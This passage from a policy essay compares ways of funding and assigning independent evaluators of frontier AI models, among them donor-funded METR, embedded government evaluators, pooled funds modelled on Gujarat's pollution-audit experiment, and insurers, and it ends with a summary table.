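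Unlike an auditor, METR relies on donors to fund its work for developers, so a developer cannot threaten its income. This is its main advantage over an IVO. But donors then pay for testing that the developer should arguably pay for, just as taxpayers do when AISI tests a model for free. It would also be hard to raise enough donations to cover every frontier developer year-round.

The other assessors have different interests. Anthropic invested in 2025 in Goodfire, which makes tools for understanding what happens inside AI models. The FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire as its auditor, but it would not stop OpenAI from doing so, even though OpenAI's main rival owns part of Goodfire.

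Anthropic compared METR's staff with the examiners who work inside large banks. Unlike METR's staff, those examiners work for a regulator, and the bank cannot dismiss them. As the Associated Press noted, AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them. METR might not soften a finding to protect its income, but it could still have to consider whether a harsh report would hurt its chance of seeing the next model.

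A law could take that choice away from the company. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published legislative proposals that included embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The draft SAFE AI Act would embed government staff with similar access, and a developer could not replace them with friendlier ones. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

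### Pooled funds and insurers

A pooled fund would make developers pay for testing without letting them choose their assessors. Every developer would pay into the fund according to a formula, and a public body would assign an assessor to each developer and pay the assessor a fixed fee. Developers could not reward or dismiss their assessors.

The best evidence on what happens when companies hire their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants and published the results in 2013. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did.

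For a randomly chosen group of plants, the economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other engineers to recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the economists made several changes at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from paying auditors from the pool.

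The lesson may carry over only partly to AI. An engineer can check a chimney reading the next day with the same instrument, but two competent testers can honestly disagree about how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Gujarat also had many auditors to assign, but few firms could test a frontier model, and a random draw might send a team without the right skills. A board that matched assessors to the danger being tested would avoid this, but it would have to resist lobbying from the five companies that paid for everything.

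Congress has considered a similar board for credit-rating agencies, which grade the safety of bonds. The companies that issue the bonds pay the agencies, which gave high grades to many mortgage investments that failed in 2008. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to let a public board assign agencies to some kinds of investment. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and issuers still choose their own raters.

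The FRONTIER Act would need only modest changes to work this way. Section 5 already lets the Under Secretary order a licensed IVO to reproduce an earlier finding. This could serve as a recheck like those in Gujarat, though the section doesn't specify who would pay. If the Under Secretary also chose each developer's IVO, and the registration fee were raised to cover the cost, most of the argument about paid auditors would no longer apply.

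An insurer could also pay. It would test a model, or hire someone to test it, before covering the developer against lawsuits, and would charge more if the model was dangerous. Unlike a hired auditor, an insurer loses money if it is too lenient. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894 with support from fire insurers worried about faulty wiring, though manufacturers now pay for its tests.

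Insurance works badly for the worst risks. Insurers base their prices on past losses, and Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion, which leaves insurers with little data. Insurers also cap what they will pay, so other people would bear most of the cost of an epidemic that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and insurers would have little reason to test for that risk thoroughly. Their findings would also be commercial secrets. Insurers are more likely to pay for tests of ordinary failures, such as leaked files and bad advice, and a law like the SAFE AI Act that made developers liable for what their models do would increase demand for those tests.

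### Matching the payer to the test

Taxes are a suitable way to pay for tests whose results the government wants for its own use. The developer should pay for extra work it requests and for checks the law requires of it, but it should not choose who carries out the compulsory checks. A levy on the largest developers is a reasonable way to fund the office that licenses assessors, because that work would not be needed without them.

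The table's entries for the SAFE AI Act and the White House deadline are partly inferred, since neither arrangement is fully in place.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who owns the results | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with $100 million a year (June draft) | Taxpayers, plus IVO licence fees | The government | The government | Yearly budgets and political control |
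| Government evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI Act draft) | Probably taxpayers | The government | Probably the government | Most measures start 18 months after it becomes law |
| Registration fee (FRONTIER Act, July) | Large developers | Nobody, as the fee pays only for a register | The government holds the register | Pays for no testing |
| New York's levy | Large developers | Nobody, as the levy pays mainly for supervision | The state holds the developers' filings | Few payers |
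| Charter fees (Jayapal) | AI companies | A new federal authority | Probably the authority | The authority depends on companies it supervises |
| Licensed IVO (FRONTIER Act, July) | Very large developers | The developer, from licensed firms | Shared by the developer and the government; the public gets a redacted copy | The developer can replace the assessor |
| Auditors hired by 31 December (White House) | Probably the developers | Probably the developers | Probably the developers | No licence and no agreed method |
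| METR inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Mostly METR's donors | The developer | METR, subject to redactions | The developer can end the access |
| Pooled fund | Developers, by formula | A public board | The board, if the law says so | Few qualified assessors |
| Insurer | Developers, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer | Little reason to test for the largest disasters |
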